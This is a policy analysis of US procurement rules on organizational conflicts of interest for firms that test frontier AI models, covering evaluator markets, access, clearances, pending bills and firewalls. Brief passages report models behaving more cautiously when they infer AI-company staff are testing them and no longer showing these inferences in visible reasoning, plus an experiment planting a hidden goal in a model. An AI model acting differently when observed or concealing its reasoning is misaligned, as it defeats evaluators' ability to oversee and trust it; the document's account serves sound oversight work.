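# Waivers and mitigation plans for organizational conflicts of interest when few firms can evaluate frontier AI models

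## Organizational conflicts of interest and the rules in force

Suppose a US federal agency hires an outside firm to test whether a new AI model could help someone build a biological weapon. Few firms have the skill to do this, and those that do often have a stake in the result. The firm might sell a competing model, or earn much of its income from the developer whose model it is testing. US procurement law treats either situation as an organizational conflict of interest, because the firm's other work or relationships may bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage in winning contracts.

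The rules on these conflicts are in subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US federal procurement contracts. *Conflict and Intrigue in Government Contracts* (Szeliga, 2006), a lawyer's guide to the field, dates detailed guidance to the early 1960s. The law firm Steptoe, in *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule*, describes the rules as basically unchanged since the 1960s. The worked examples in *Subpart 9.5* (2026) involve submarine powerplants, rocket fuels and lasers. Applying the rules to AI evaluation therefore largely means fitting general language to a case the drafters did not foresee.

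The FAR's formal definition, which Szeliga quotes, is broad. It covers anyone who is "unable or potentially unable to render impartial assistance or advice" to the government because of other activities or relationships, anyone whose objectivity "is or might be otherwise impaired", and anyone with an unfair competitive advantage. An agency can find a conflict from the firm's position alone, without showing that the firm shaded its findings or would do so. The conflict can also come from the firm's other business rather than the contract in question.

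### The three types

The courts and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional agency that decides protests against contract awards, sort these conflicts into three types. Congress used the names of these types in a December 2022 law, which, as Schwabe's *Understanding the Proposed Updates to Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules* explains, directed the council that writes the FAR to update its definitions. The text of subpart 9.5 now in force still does not use those names.

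*Unequal access to information* arises when a firm's government work gives it nonpublic information that helps it win a contract. Suppose an agency hires a firm that builds AI models to test models' skill at cyberattacks, using problems the government keeps secret. If the agency later buys a model for its own security work and scores the bids on similar problems, the firm will have already seen problems of that kind and could have trained its model to solve them.

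*Biased ground rules* arise when a firm has helped write the requirements for a contract it may compete for. A testing company might draft an agency's specification for dangerous-capability tests and, intentionally or not, tailor it to the testing software it sells. *Subpart 9.5* gives an older example of the same conflict. A company that defines the performance characteristics an agency will require of rocket fuels may not receive the follow-on contract to develop or produce the fuels.

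The opening case involves *impaired objectivity*, a conflict in which the contractor's judgment for the government could affect its other interests. A developer that tests a rival's model has this conflict, and so does an evaluation company that depends on the tested developer for revenue or access to models.

Impaired objectivity is the hardest of the three to deal with. Unequal access and biased ground rules distort the competition for a contract, which the agency controls. It can give every bidder the same information, or keep the firm that wrote a specification out of the bidding that follows. Impaired objectivity affects the work itself. Someone testing a frontier model (a model at or near the most capable level in existence) makes many choices that an outsider cannot easily check, such as which tasks to set, how much effort to put into drawing out the model's best performance, how to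 score a partly right answer, and when to stop. A tester who stops early will tend to find less, and a report of "no dangerous capability found" reads the same whether the model lacked the capability or the tester did not look very hard.

The agency cannot always tell which way an evaluator is biased, so it cannot simply correct for the bias. A rival developer might gain from a harsh finding that delays a competitor's release. But the agency will probably hold the rival's own next model to the same standard, which gives the rival a reason to prefer a lenient standard. An evaluator that depends on developers for its income has a clearer incentive to be lenient, though it may also want to protect a reputation for rigor.

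GAO held in a 1995 decision, which Szeliga cites, that there is no basis for distinguishing a firm from its affiliates when the concern is biased ground rules or impaired objectivity. By that reasoning, a developer that set up a separate evaluation subsidiary would have the same conflict as if it did the evaluations itself. It is less clear whether a minority investment or a large cloud-computing contract between two companies has the same effect. Neither would normally make them affiliates, but each is certainly a "relationship" the definition covers.

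### What subpart 9.5 requires

The rules currently exist in two versions. One is the codified text, in the edition of the FAR effective 13 March 2026. The other is the text in *FAR Overhaul*, which resulted from a 2025 executive order to simplify the whole regulation. Agencies apply the overhauled text through class deviations, which are standing authorizations to depart from the codified rules. The White House budget office, which oversees procurement policy, dates the first of these deviations to 2025 (OMB 2026). The law firm Wiley reported in September 2026, in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, that virtually all federal agencies had adopted them.

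The codified and overhauled versions of the FAR are almost the same on conflicts of interest. The overhaul cut or reorganized much of Part 9 and removed two subparts entirely, but it kept Subpart 9.5 nearly word for word, mostly changing "shall" to "must". The Office of Personnel Management adopted the new text through a memorandum, *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 9* (Manning, 2026), which lists the subpart as retained with plain-language edits and instructs staff to follow the overhauled version instead of the codified one. Formal rules to replace both versions are pending.

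The two underlying principles in section 9.505 are "preventing the existence of conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment" (9.505(a)) and preventing unfair competitive advantage (9.505(b)). Four specific rules follow, on systems engineering, drafting specifications, evaluating offers, and access to other companies' proprietary information. Under the section, conflicts may also arise in situations these rules do not cover, and officials should examine each contract on its facts, using "common sense, good judgment, and sound discretion".

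Section 9.504 requires the contracting officer, the official with authority to award and manage a contract, to identify and evaluate potential conflicts as early as possible and to "avoid, neutralize, or mitigate" the significant ones before award. The subpart does not define these three verbs. In ordinary usage, an agency avoids a conflict by keeping the firm out of the work that would create it, neutralizes a conflict by cancelling its effect, and mitigates one by reducing it to a level the government accepts. A mitigation plan is a written set of measures for doing this.

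Two features of 9.504 favor awarding the contract. First, the officer must award to the apparent winner unless a conflict of interest cannot be avoided or mitigated, and before withholding the award must tell the firm why and give it a reasonable chance to respond. Second, the officer should avoid unnecessary delay and paperwork, and must formally document a judgment only when there is a substantive conflict issue. If the conflict remains and the agency still wants the firm, the officer can request a waiver, which is a written decision to set the rule aside in that case.

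The rule that sounds closest to AI evaluation is 9.505-3, "Providing evaluation services". Under it, an agency may not hire a contractor to evaluate the contractor's own offers or a competitor's (bids to sell the government products or services) unless proper safeguards ensure objectivity. The rule applies directly if an agency is choosing which model to buy and pays one developer to score another developer's bid.

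A safety evaluation is usually different, because the agency wants to know whether a model headed for public release is dangerous, and the developer may not be offering the agency anything. Read literally, 9.505-3 does not cover that case. It also does not cover an evaluator who judges a customer's product, because it mentions only the contractor's own offers and those of a competitor. An evaluation company that depends on fees from the developer it tests would fall outside 9.505-3 for both reasons.

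The objection to a conflicted safety evaluator therefore rests mainly on the general principle in 9.505(a). That basis is sound enough, because section 9.502 lists "technical evaluations" among the kinds of work in which conflicts are more likely, and testing a model for dangerous capabilities is a technical evaluation in the ordinary sense. But the principle leaves more to the contracting officer's judgment than section 9.505-3, which sets a prohibition that can be lifted only with safeguards. Under 9.505(a), the officer has to decide for each contract whether two roles conflict, whether the conflict is significant, and what response would be adequate.

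In the subpart's example 9.508(i), an agency that regulates an industry wants a system for evaluating and processing license applications. Contractor X helps to develop the system and process the applications. The agency should bar Contractor X from consulting for any of the applicants during this work and for a reasonable period afterwards. The worry is that a firm helping the government judge companies would also be taking money from them, and it arises even though no one in the example is selling the government a product. An evaluator that tests models for an agency and advises developers on the side is in a very similar position.

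The analogy has limits. The United States does not license frontier models, so there are no applicants in the strict sense, only developers whose models the government examines. The example covers consulting during and after the government work, but not a firm that consulted for a developer the year before, owns shares in one, or needs a developer's goodwill to get access to the next model. The subpart also offers it as an illustration to help officials apply the general rules. Still, the remedy in the example is an outright bar on the outside work, with no suggestion that Contractor X could keep its clients by separating two groups of employees.

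### Who decides

The contracting officer makes the first judgment about a conflict of interest and does most of the work of assessing it. Under Subpart 9.5, the officer should take advice from lawyers and technical specialists, and look for information first inside the government and in readily available outside sources, such as credit rating services, trade journals and business directories. Those sources are more useful for assessing an established defense contractor than a young AI evaluation company. Directories are unlikely to list the terms on which a developer gives an evaluator early access to a model or free computing credits.

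In practice the officer will have to ask the firms about their conflicts. Many agencies have standard clauses for this, as Szeliga describes. Some require a bidder to disclose its conflicts or certify that it has none, and some require it to report conflicts that arise after award. Reporting after award seems especially important for AI evaluators, since a company with no ties to a developer when it wins a contract may sign one as a client a few months later. A firm that makes a false or incomplete disclosure can lose the contract and face other penalties. In a 2003 case that Szeliga cites, a federal appeals court upheld a judgment under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, because a contractor had failed to disclose a proposed subcontractor's conflict.

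When a planned contract may involve a significant conflict, section 9.504 requires the contracting officer to recommend a course of action to the head of the contracting activity, the senior official over a buying organization, before the agency invites bids. Section 9.506 instead requires the officer to submit a written analysis to the chief of the contracting office for approval, unless the agency designates someone more senior. The reviewing official must weigh the benefits and drawbacks for the government and for prospective contractors, and then approve, change or reject the recommendation in writing. The contracting officer must resolve the conflict in line with that decision before awarding the contract.

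GAO reviews a conflict decision only if a firm that lost a competition, or could not enter it, files a bid protest, which is a formal challenge to a solicitation or contract award. GAO then tests whether the contracting officer's inquiry was reasonable, rather than deciding the conflict question afresh. The officer must have looked meaningfully into the other interests of the firm in question and reached a conclusion that the facts support. The protester has to present hard facts, not just suspicion. A decision is difficult to overturn if the officer investigated carefully and recorded the reasons, which is a good argument for documenting more than 9.504 requires. GAO's decisions are formally recommendations, but agencies nearly always follow them.

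Szeliga summarizes two 2001 GAO decisions on protests by the contractor Johnson Controls. GAO upheld the first protest, which argued that the winning firm had a conflict. The winner then put a mitigation plan in place, and when Johnson Controls protested again six months later, GAO denied the protest. In 2004, the US Court of Federal Claims, which also hears bid protests, ruled against an agency that had neither mitigated nor waived a conflict.

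This outside check is weaker in a thin market, where so few suppliers are capable that excluding some may leave none. Only an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest can protest. If an agency finds only one firm able to test a model for a certain danger, there may be no losing competitor to protest. The model's developer cannot protest unless it was seeking the same contract, and members of the public who would bear the risk of a bad evaluation have no standing. The only review may then be the judgment of the contracting officer and the approving official.

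### Where the rules stop

Subpart 9.5 applies to companies and nonprofit organizations, including nonprofits that the government created or largely funds, and Szeliga notes that it extends to subcontractors. It does not cover purchases by the few agencies that are not subject to the FAR, such as the Federal Aviation Administration. Section 9.502(d) also excludes acquisitions that come under an agency's own conflict-of-interest statute, such as the one the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had since 1978.

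A larger gap is that subpart 9.5 does not cover agreements other than procurement contracts. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, a federal laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not money, to joint research with a company. The law authorizing these agreements distinguishes them from procurement contracts. An "other transaction" is an agreement that certain agencies, notably the Defense Department, may use for research and prototypes without following the FAR. An agency can write conflict-of-interest terms into either kind of agreement, but subpart 9.5 does not require it to. GAO also reviews other transactions more narrowly, generally considering only whether the agency should have used a procurement contract instead.

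Most of the prominent federal agreements with AI developers appear to fall in this gap, although the legal form of some is not public. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing center, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the standards agency that houses it. NIST calls the new arrangements only "agreements". The center's first such arrangements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, were memoranda of understanding, and NIST says its earlier partnerships have since been renegotiated. NIST describes nothing that resembles a purchase of services. The developers supply the models, often with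 safeguards reduced or removed, and the government tests them.

The Defense Department's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are easier to classify. They were other transactions for prototypes, made in mid-2025 and worth up to $200 million each. Their purpose was to develop AI tools for the department, not to test models for danger. But they show that a developer can do a great deal of business with the government without any review under subpart 9.5.

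Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, created a voluntary, classified assessment of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, which is also not a purchase. Mingyan Liu explains in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, that participating developers make certain models available to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu criticizes this combination because no outside expert can catch mistakes. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News reported on it the following month in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

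Subpart 9.5 covers contractors' conflicts, so it does not apply when government employees do the evaluating, and it offers no remedy for other threats to their independence, such as pressure from the White House. For example, officials at the Commerce center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 2026. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

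The FAR's rules on organizational conflicts of interest apply once the government pays for help. If the Commerce center hires a company to write test questions, run the tests or interpret the results, it will ordinarily use a procurement contract for services. The contracting officer then has to examine that company's ties to developers, even if the government's own agreement with the developer is a memorandum of understanding that the FAR does not cover.

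## Finding out who can evaluate frontier models without a conflict

An agency that wants outside help with an AI evaluation may hear, sometimes from the firm it hopes to hire, that nobody else can do the work. The contracting officer should check this claim before relying on it, because a weak mitigation plan or a waiver is much easier to defend if there is no alternative. Part 10 of the FAR requires agencies to research the market before most sizeable purchases. For an AI evaluation, the officer has to find out who could run the test and who pays, owns or supplies each candidate.

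### The thin-market argument

The strongest form of the argument starts with what an evaluator needs. It needs people who can draw out a model's best performance and specialists in the danger being tested, such as virologists. It needs access to the model, often before release and with the safeguards switched off, which the developer can grant or refuse. It needs enough computing power to run a large model thousands of times. If the test touches on weapons, it also needs staff with security clearances and rooms approved for classified work. Many organizations have one or two of these, but very few have all four, and those few tend to have close ties to developers because they gained their skill and access by working with them.

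If the government excludes every firm with a conflict, it may get no evaluation, or one from a firm that doesn't know much about testing frontier models. The second outcome could be worse, because a poor test that finds no problems looks reassuring. A competent evaluator with a known bias would at least produce findings that officials could check for that bias.

Published versions of parts of this argument are mostly about audits of AI companies, not federal contracts. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, spoke to Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a September 2026 article in Scientific American. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role it lacks. By that standard, hardly anyone outside a frontier developer could put together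 a full team.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, noted in comments on OpenAI's proposed federal framework that the framework's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. This only partly supports the thin-market argument. If nobody has a settled method, good evaluation is hard to buy from anyone, but the established firms also have less of a lead over newcomers than they might claim.

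Other writers think there are few evaluators only because nobody has built a market for them. Fathom, an advocacy group, wants the government to license competing evaluators, and its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, expects this to create "a competitive market of independent verifiers". The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, use fees from participating companies to help new auditors enter the market, and assign auditors to audits so that developers could no longer choose their own. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, a member of the Carnegie Endowment's technology team called federal third-party evaluation a very good way to build capacity quickly.

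These replies are fairly convincing about the market in a few years, but they do not help an official who needs a test done next month. The thin-market argument is therefore strongest for urgent, classified work on an unreleased model, and it weakens each time an agency uses it for a need it could have foreseen. Federal law already bars agencies from skipping competition because they failed to plan ahead, and the same principle seems right for conflict waivers.

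Chiodo's standard is also stricter than most contracts require. An agency usually wants to answer a specific question, such as whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus, rather than audit everything a developer does. Virologists have much of the expertise needed to answer that question. When the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built a test of practical virology knowledge in 2025, they relied on working scientists to write the questions. An official will find many more candidates by asking who can write, run or score a particular test than by asking who can audit a frontier developer.

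### Who could do the work in late 2026

The table lists the main candidates. Several of the figures date from 2024 or 2025, and a contracting officer would need to update them.

| Evaluator | Size or funding | Examples of its work | Ties to developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), US Commerce Department | $10 million a year, according to ABC News | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, by NIST's count | No stake in the results; needs developers' consent for early access |
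| US national laboratories and other federally funded research centers | Thousands of staff at the largest laboratories, few of them AI evaluators | Work with Anthropic on detecting nuclear-weapons questions, announced in 2025 | Some laboratories use developers' models under partnerships |
| AI Security Institute, Britain | About £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | More than 30 models by the end of 2025 | Needs developers' consent for early access; Anthropic and Amazon back one of its research funds |
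| METR, US nonprofit | $17 million philanthropic grant in 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-5 and several earlier models | Takes no payment for evaluations; has accepted free access and computing credits |
| Apollo Research, Britain | Small specialist team that began as a nonprofit | Tests for deception in OpenAI's o1 and an early Claude Opus 4 | Early access from developers; joint research with OpenAI in 2025 |
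| Irregular, security company | $80 million from investors by September 2025 | Cyberattack tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models | Developers are customers |
| Gray Swan, security company | Private company with Carnegie Mellon founders | A 2025 contest to break the safeguards of 22 models | Developers have sponsored its contests; a co-founder joined OpenAI's board in 2024 |
| Scale AI, data company | Valued at about $29 billion in 2025 | A chemistry benchmark with CAISI in 2026 | Sells data services to developers; Meta owns about half |
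| The developers | Far larger than any evaluator above | OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 | Each one competes with the developer under test, or is that developer |

CAISI (now CAISSI) is the natural place to start, because an agency that has CAISI's federal staff run a test has no contractor conflict to resolve. According to NIST, it can test models in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CAISI teamed up in March with OpenMined, a nonprofit, to work out how to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. CAISI also has an evaluation partnership with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency.

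CAISI may not have the capacity to evaluate frontier models. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) puts its appropriation for the 2026 fiscal year at up to $10 million. If each employee costs $300,000 a year with overheads (an illustrative figure), that would pay for 33 people and leave nothing for computing. A House committee has approved a bill to authorize $20 million a year through 2032. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much CAISI would need. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire.

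CAISI has had unstable leadership as well as money problems. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired that director within days, according to ABC News. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and the head of NIST took over as acting director. An official has to ask the center whether it can take on another evaluation, because the count of 40 evaluations does not show how much work each one took. An evaluation might be an automated benchmark run or several weeks of work by specialists.

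CAISI also has interests of its own, even if subpart 9.5 does not cover them. The Commerce Department made CAISI industry's main point of contact in government for AI testing, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues in *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* that the executive branch has no incentive to look for hidden bias in its own favor, and that developers depend on the executive for contracts, chip export licenses and much else. The foundation wants Congress to place an evaluator in GAO or in a new body outside the president's control. This concern seems secondary when testing whether a model can design a pathogen, but it would matter much more when testing whether a model favors the administration.

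NIST has a separate program, the AI Technology Evaluation, that grades models' performance in selected areas using data that only the program provides (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). That may be enough for an agency choosing software, but probably not for one worried about weapons.

Unlike most private evaluators, the national laboratories have cleared staff, secure buildings, and people who understand how weapons work. Most are federally funded research and development centers, which universities, companies or nonprofits run under long-term government contracts. RAND and MITRE run other such centers. Section 35.017 of the FAR requires these centers to operate objectively and independently and to be free from organizational conflicts of interest. This is stricter than subpart 9.5, which lets an ordinary contractor mitigate a conflict and keep the work. An agency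 that does not sponsor a center can usually place work there if the sponsor agrees.

Requiring the laboratories to be free of conflicts does not guarantee that they are. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to supply models for scientific work at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, and an official would want to know how much those laboratories now depend on the arrangement before asking them to test an OpenAI model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would give the laboratories a larger role. They would join NIST and the defense, intelligence and health agencies in setting hazard levels for AI, much as the Energy Department already does for nuclear facilities.

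Britain's institute is the best-funded government evaluator. ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British figure, which implies a British budget of around $80 million a year. The two institutes tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI together in late 2024, so they have a precedent for sharing the work. A US agency would normally arrange such work between governments, outside subpart 9.5. But the British government wants AI companies to invest in the country and has signed partnership agreements with several, so the institute is not free of outside interests.

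Fees are a poor measure of an evaluator's independence, as METR's case shows. Unlike the commercial firms, METR takes no money from developers for evaluations. But a developer could stop giving it early access to models, which would leave it little to evaluate before release. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. METR was unusually open about this. An official should ask every candidate whether it has accepted similar terms, because an evaluator that needs the developer's permission to publish may also need permission to tell the government what it knows.

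Some evidence suggests that evaluators who depend on developers for access do not always produce lenient findings. In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic published the advice. But Anthropic did not release that version, so the finding did the company little harm. This case does not show what would happen if a harsh report threatened a launch.

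The commercial testers have the most direct conflicts, because developers are their customers. One of them, Scale AI, has also worked for the government. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. If Scale writes the questions and CAISI scores the answers, Scale has less room to favor one company's model, but it could still choose topics that model handles well or sell developers training data on the same subjects.

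The developers have the most skill, and the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic shows that they can test a rival's model if the rival agrees. They may soon do more of this testing together. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cited a CNN report that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. Such a body might have excellent staff and access, but it would be a poor source of impartial advice to the government if the companies it tested paid for it and chose its leaders.

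Any inventory of this kind goes out of date quickly, and the current one soon will. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in September 2026 that covers independent audits, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord is nonbinding. On 3 December, company leaders and the administration's AI task force set deadlines, including one at the end of the month for hiring external safety auditors, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also lists January dates for control standards and board reviews.

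Six of the richest companies in the world may be hiring from this small pool of evaluators within the same few weeks, so a firm with no developer clients in November might have one by January. An agency that expects to need an evaluator in 2027 has good reason to approach candidates now and to ask about contracts they are negotiating as well as those they have signed.

An agency can look for evaluators without conflicts at little cost by publishing a request for information, which doesn't commit it to buy anything. It could ask firms what share of their income comes from developers and their investors, what shares they and the developers hold in each other, whether they receive free or discounted computing, and on what terms they get access to models. It should also ask who can review a report before the government sees it. The agency is unlikely to find a firm with no conflicts at all, but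 it may well find an available firm with no ties to the developer whose model is being tested, which is often what it needs. A company that works only for Anthropic has a different conflict when testing a Google model than when testing Claude.

### Shortages of skill, access and clearances

If an official finds that few qualified firms are available, the next step is to identify what is in short supply, because different shortages have different remedies. An agency can cause or prolong some shortages itself.

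Money can relieve the shortage of skilled evaluators, though slowly. Most federal salaries are capped a little under $200,000, while senior researchers at frontier developers can earn several times that. Special hiring authority, a larger budget for CAISI and longer contracts for outside evaluators would help. Medicine and nuclear regulation have faced similar shortages of independent experts.

Spending more would not settle every technical question. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reported in August that frontier models behave differently depending on who they infer the user is. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with users they inferred were employees of AI companies. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer reveal these inferences in their visible reasoning and that the field does not really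 know how to solve the problem. This weakens the case for assuming that a developer's own testers must be the most accurate, because even if they have the most experience with the model, they may get more guarded behavior from it than an outsider would.

Developers control who can access their unreleased models. If a developer gives access only to two evaluators it favors, no one else can test the model, even if many others have the skill. An official who treats this as a natural shortage of evaluators is in effect letting the developer choose the government's contractor. The agency should first ask the developer to give another evaluator access. CAISI's agreements already allow evaluators from across government to take part, and an agency could ask whether the terms would also let a contractor work under CAISI's supervision.

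How much access an evaluator gets matters as well as who gets it. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. The teams that succeeded had access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and training data. A team that could only send the model questions failed, and the Foundation for American Innovation points out that most outside auditors have only that kind of access. The experiment concerned one planted goal in one model, so it does not show that every test needs the weights. For example, someone checking whether a model gives dangerous chemical instructions can learn a lot by asking it. But an agency that accepts question-only access may wrongly conclude that outside evaluators lack skill when the problem is their limited access.

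Chiodo adds that auditors also need to talk to the people who built the system, because a million documents can leave them as helpless as none. A developer that wants to limit scrutiny could therefore keep a promise of broad access and still give an evaluator little useful information.

The government has two ways to require access. It can refuse to buy a company's models unless independent evaluators can test them, though this would affect only developers that want federal business. OpenAI's proposed framework included a similar condition on procurement. Congress could also require access by law. Neither step is necessary for models whose weights anyone can download. CAISI evaluated the Chinese developer DeepSeek's model before the May 2026 agreements, as Nextgov/FCW noted in *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. For such open models, the claim that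 only firms close to the developer can evaluate them is very weak.

The shortage of clearances is the one the government has most clearly created itself. A company cannot apply for a facility clearance on its own. An agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the process often takes many months. An agency can relieve the shortage without new legislation by sponsoring evaluators before it needs them, though foreign ownership or control complicates the process and could affect evaluators based abroad. For an urgent test, the national laboratories are the obvious alternative because they already have cleared people and buildings.

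Computing power matters less than the thin-market argument implies, because the government can pay for it. Developers and cloud companies often give evaluators free credits, which make the evaluators dependent on them. An agency could remove that dependence for a modest sum by supplying the computing itself. This is one of the few ties in the table that a contracting officer could remove without asking the evaluator to give up any business.

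An official can use these distinctions to test a firm's claim that it is irreplaceable. If the firm is the only candidate because the developer refuses to admit others, the agency should press the developer to admit them. If it is the only candidate with a clearance, the agency should ask how soon a second firm could get one. The claim is most credible when the agency has offered access, computing and sponsorship to several evaluators and cannot find another with the necessary skill.

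### What the bills in Congress would change

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three frontier AI bills that were under consideration in early December 2026. Each would change who evaluates frontier models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. For evaluators, the main difference is whether the government tests models itself or oversees private testing.

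The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. One of the sponsors, Representative Celeste Maloy, described this as bringing in "an outside set of eyes" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Embedding evaluators would do the most to end the shortage of access, since developers could no longer choose whether to be tested. It would also reduce the government's need for conflicted contractors. But the government would have to hire many skilled people, far more than CAISI could hire on its present budget. If it used contractors to fill the remaining positions, it would face the same conflict problem inside the developers' offices.

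Evaluators who work inside a company also risk becoming too close to its staff to criticize them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that developers should admit outside evaluators and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Lilian Edwards, a British law professor, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo said that auditors who go for drinks with the staff find it hard to criticize them. Government evaluators would work beside the same staff, although the government would pay them. Rotating evaluators between companies might help.

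The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies that would check developers' models under government oversight. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Trahan and Obernolte introduced the original version in July, but Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revision.

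The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* describes the earlier Obernolte-Trahan proposal, under which CAISI would have decided what level of risk was acceptable, with advice from the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. The verifiers would have monitored risk continuously and reported to CAISI at least twice a year. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the broader draft from which the FRONTIER Act came would have moved CAISI out of NIST and authorized $100 million a year for it. Under this approach, CAISI would need enough skill to judge the verifiers, even though the verifiers would do most of the testing.

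A licensing system would probably bring more firms and trained staff into the market, which partly answers the thin-market argument. But more of those firms could also have developers as clients. Even a licensed verifier would have impaired objectivity if OpenAI paid it to check its models each year and a federal agency then hired it to test one of them. A larger market would help the agency only if some of the verifiers did not work for OpenAI.

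Who chooses and pays the verifier therefore matters a great deal. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. The bill would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours to report certain imminent dangers. The payment rule would prevent bonuses for clean reports, but a developer could still hire a more agreeable evaluator the following year. The Federation of American Scientists clearinghouse would address that problem more directly, because the developer would help fund the audit without choosing the auditor.

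None of these bills is law. Those already introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, the new government evaluators would probably not start work until the second half of 2028.

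## Firewalls and why GAO says they do not restore objectivity

Even after searching the market, a contracting officer may be left with a candidate that has a conflict. That firm will often offer a firewall, a barrier to information flow between parts of a firm or between firms. Firewalls are familiar and let the firm keep both lines of business. GAO accepts that a good firewall can cure unequal access to information, but it has held for about three decades that firewalls do almost nothing for impaired objectivity, which is the more serious conflict when a firm tests AI models.

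Subpart 9.5 does not define a firewall. The Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA proposed a definition in *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), a January 2025 Federal Register notice that would have rewritten the conflict rules. The proposal is not in force, but its definition lists what a firewall can include: organizational and physical separation, limits on who can enter certain workspaces or use certain information systems, independent pay systems, and nondisclosure agreements for both individuals and organizations.

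At an AI developer, a firewall could mean that the people who test models for the government have their own managers, a locked office, and separate code and computing accounts. They would sign agreements not to discuss the work with colleagues, and their bonuses would not depend on sales of the developer's models. These measures control what people know, except for the bonus rule, which affects their incentives.

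### Why a firewall can cure unequal access to information

Unequal access to information harms a competition only if the information reaches the people writing a bid. Employees who learn something nonpublic while working for the government can pass it to colleagues who are writing a bid, and those colleagues can use it to make a better or cheaper offer. If a firewall prevents this, the bid writers know no more than their competitors do, even though others at the firm still have the information.

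GAO's *Johnson Controls World Services, Inc.* (2001) shows how valuable information from another contract can be to a bidder. The winning bidder for support services at Fort Benning, Georgia, had a subcontractor, Innolog, that ran an Army database of equipment repairs under another contract. The Army told every bidder that the base had 19,612 weapons and had processed 1,497 repair orders for them in 1997. Innolog could also see which types of weapon needed repairs and which parts the repairs used. A bidder with those details could work out how to do the job with fewer or less skilled staff. An effective barrier between Innolog's database staff and the people writing the bid would have removed that advantage.

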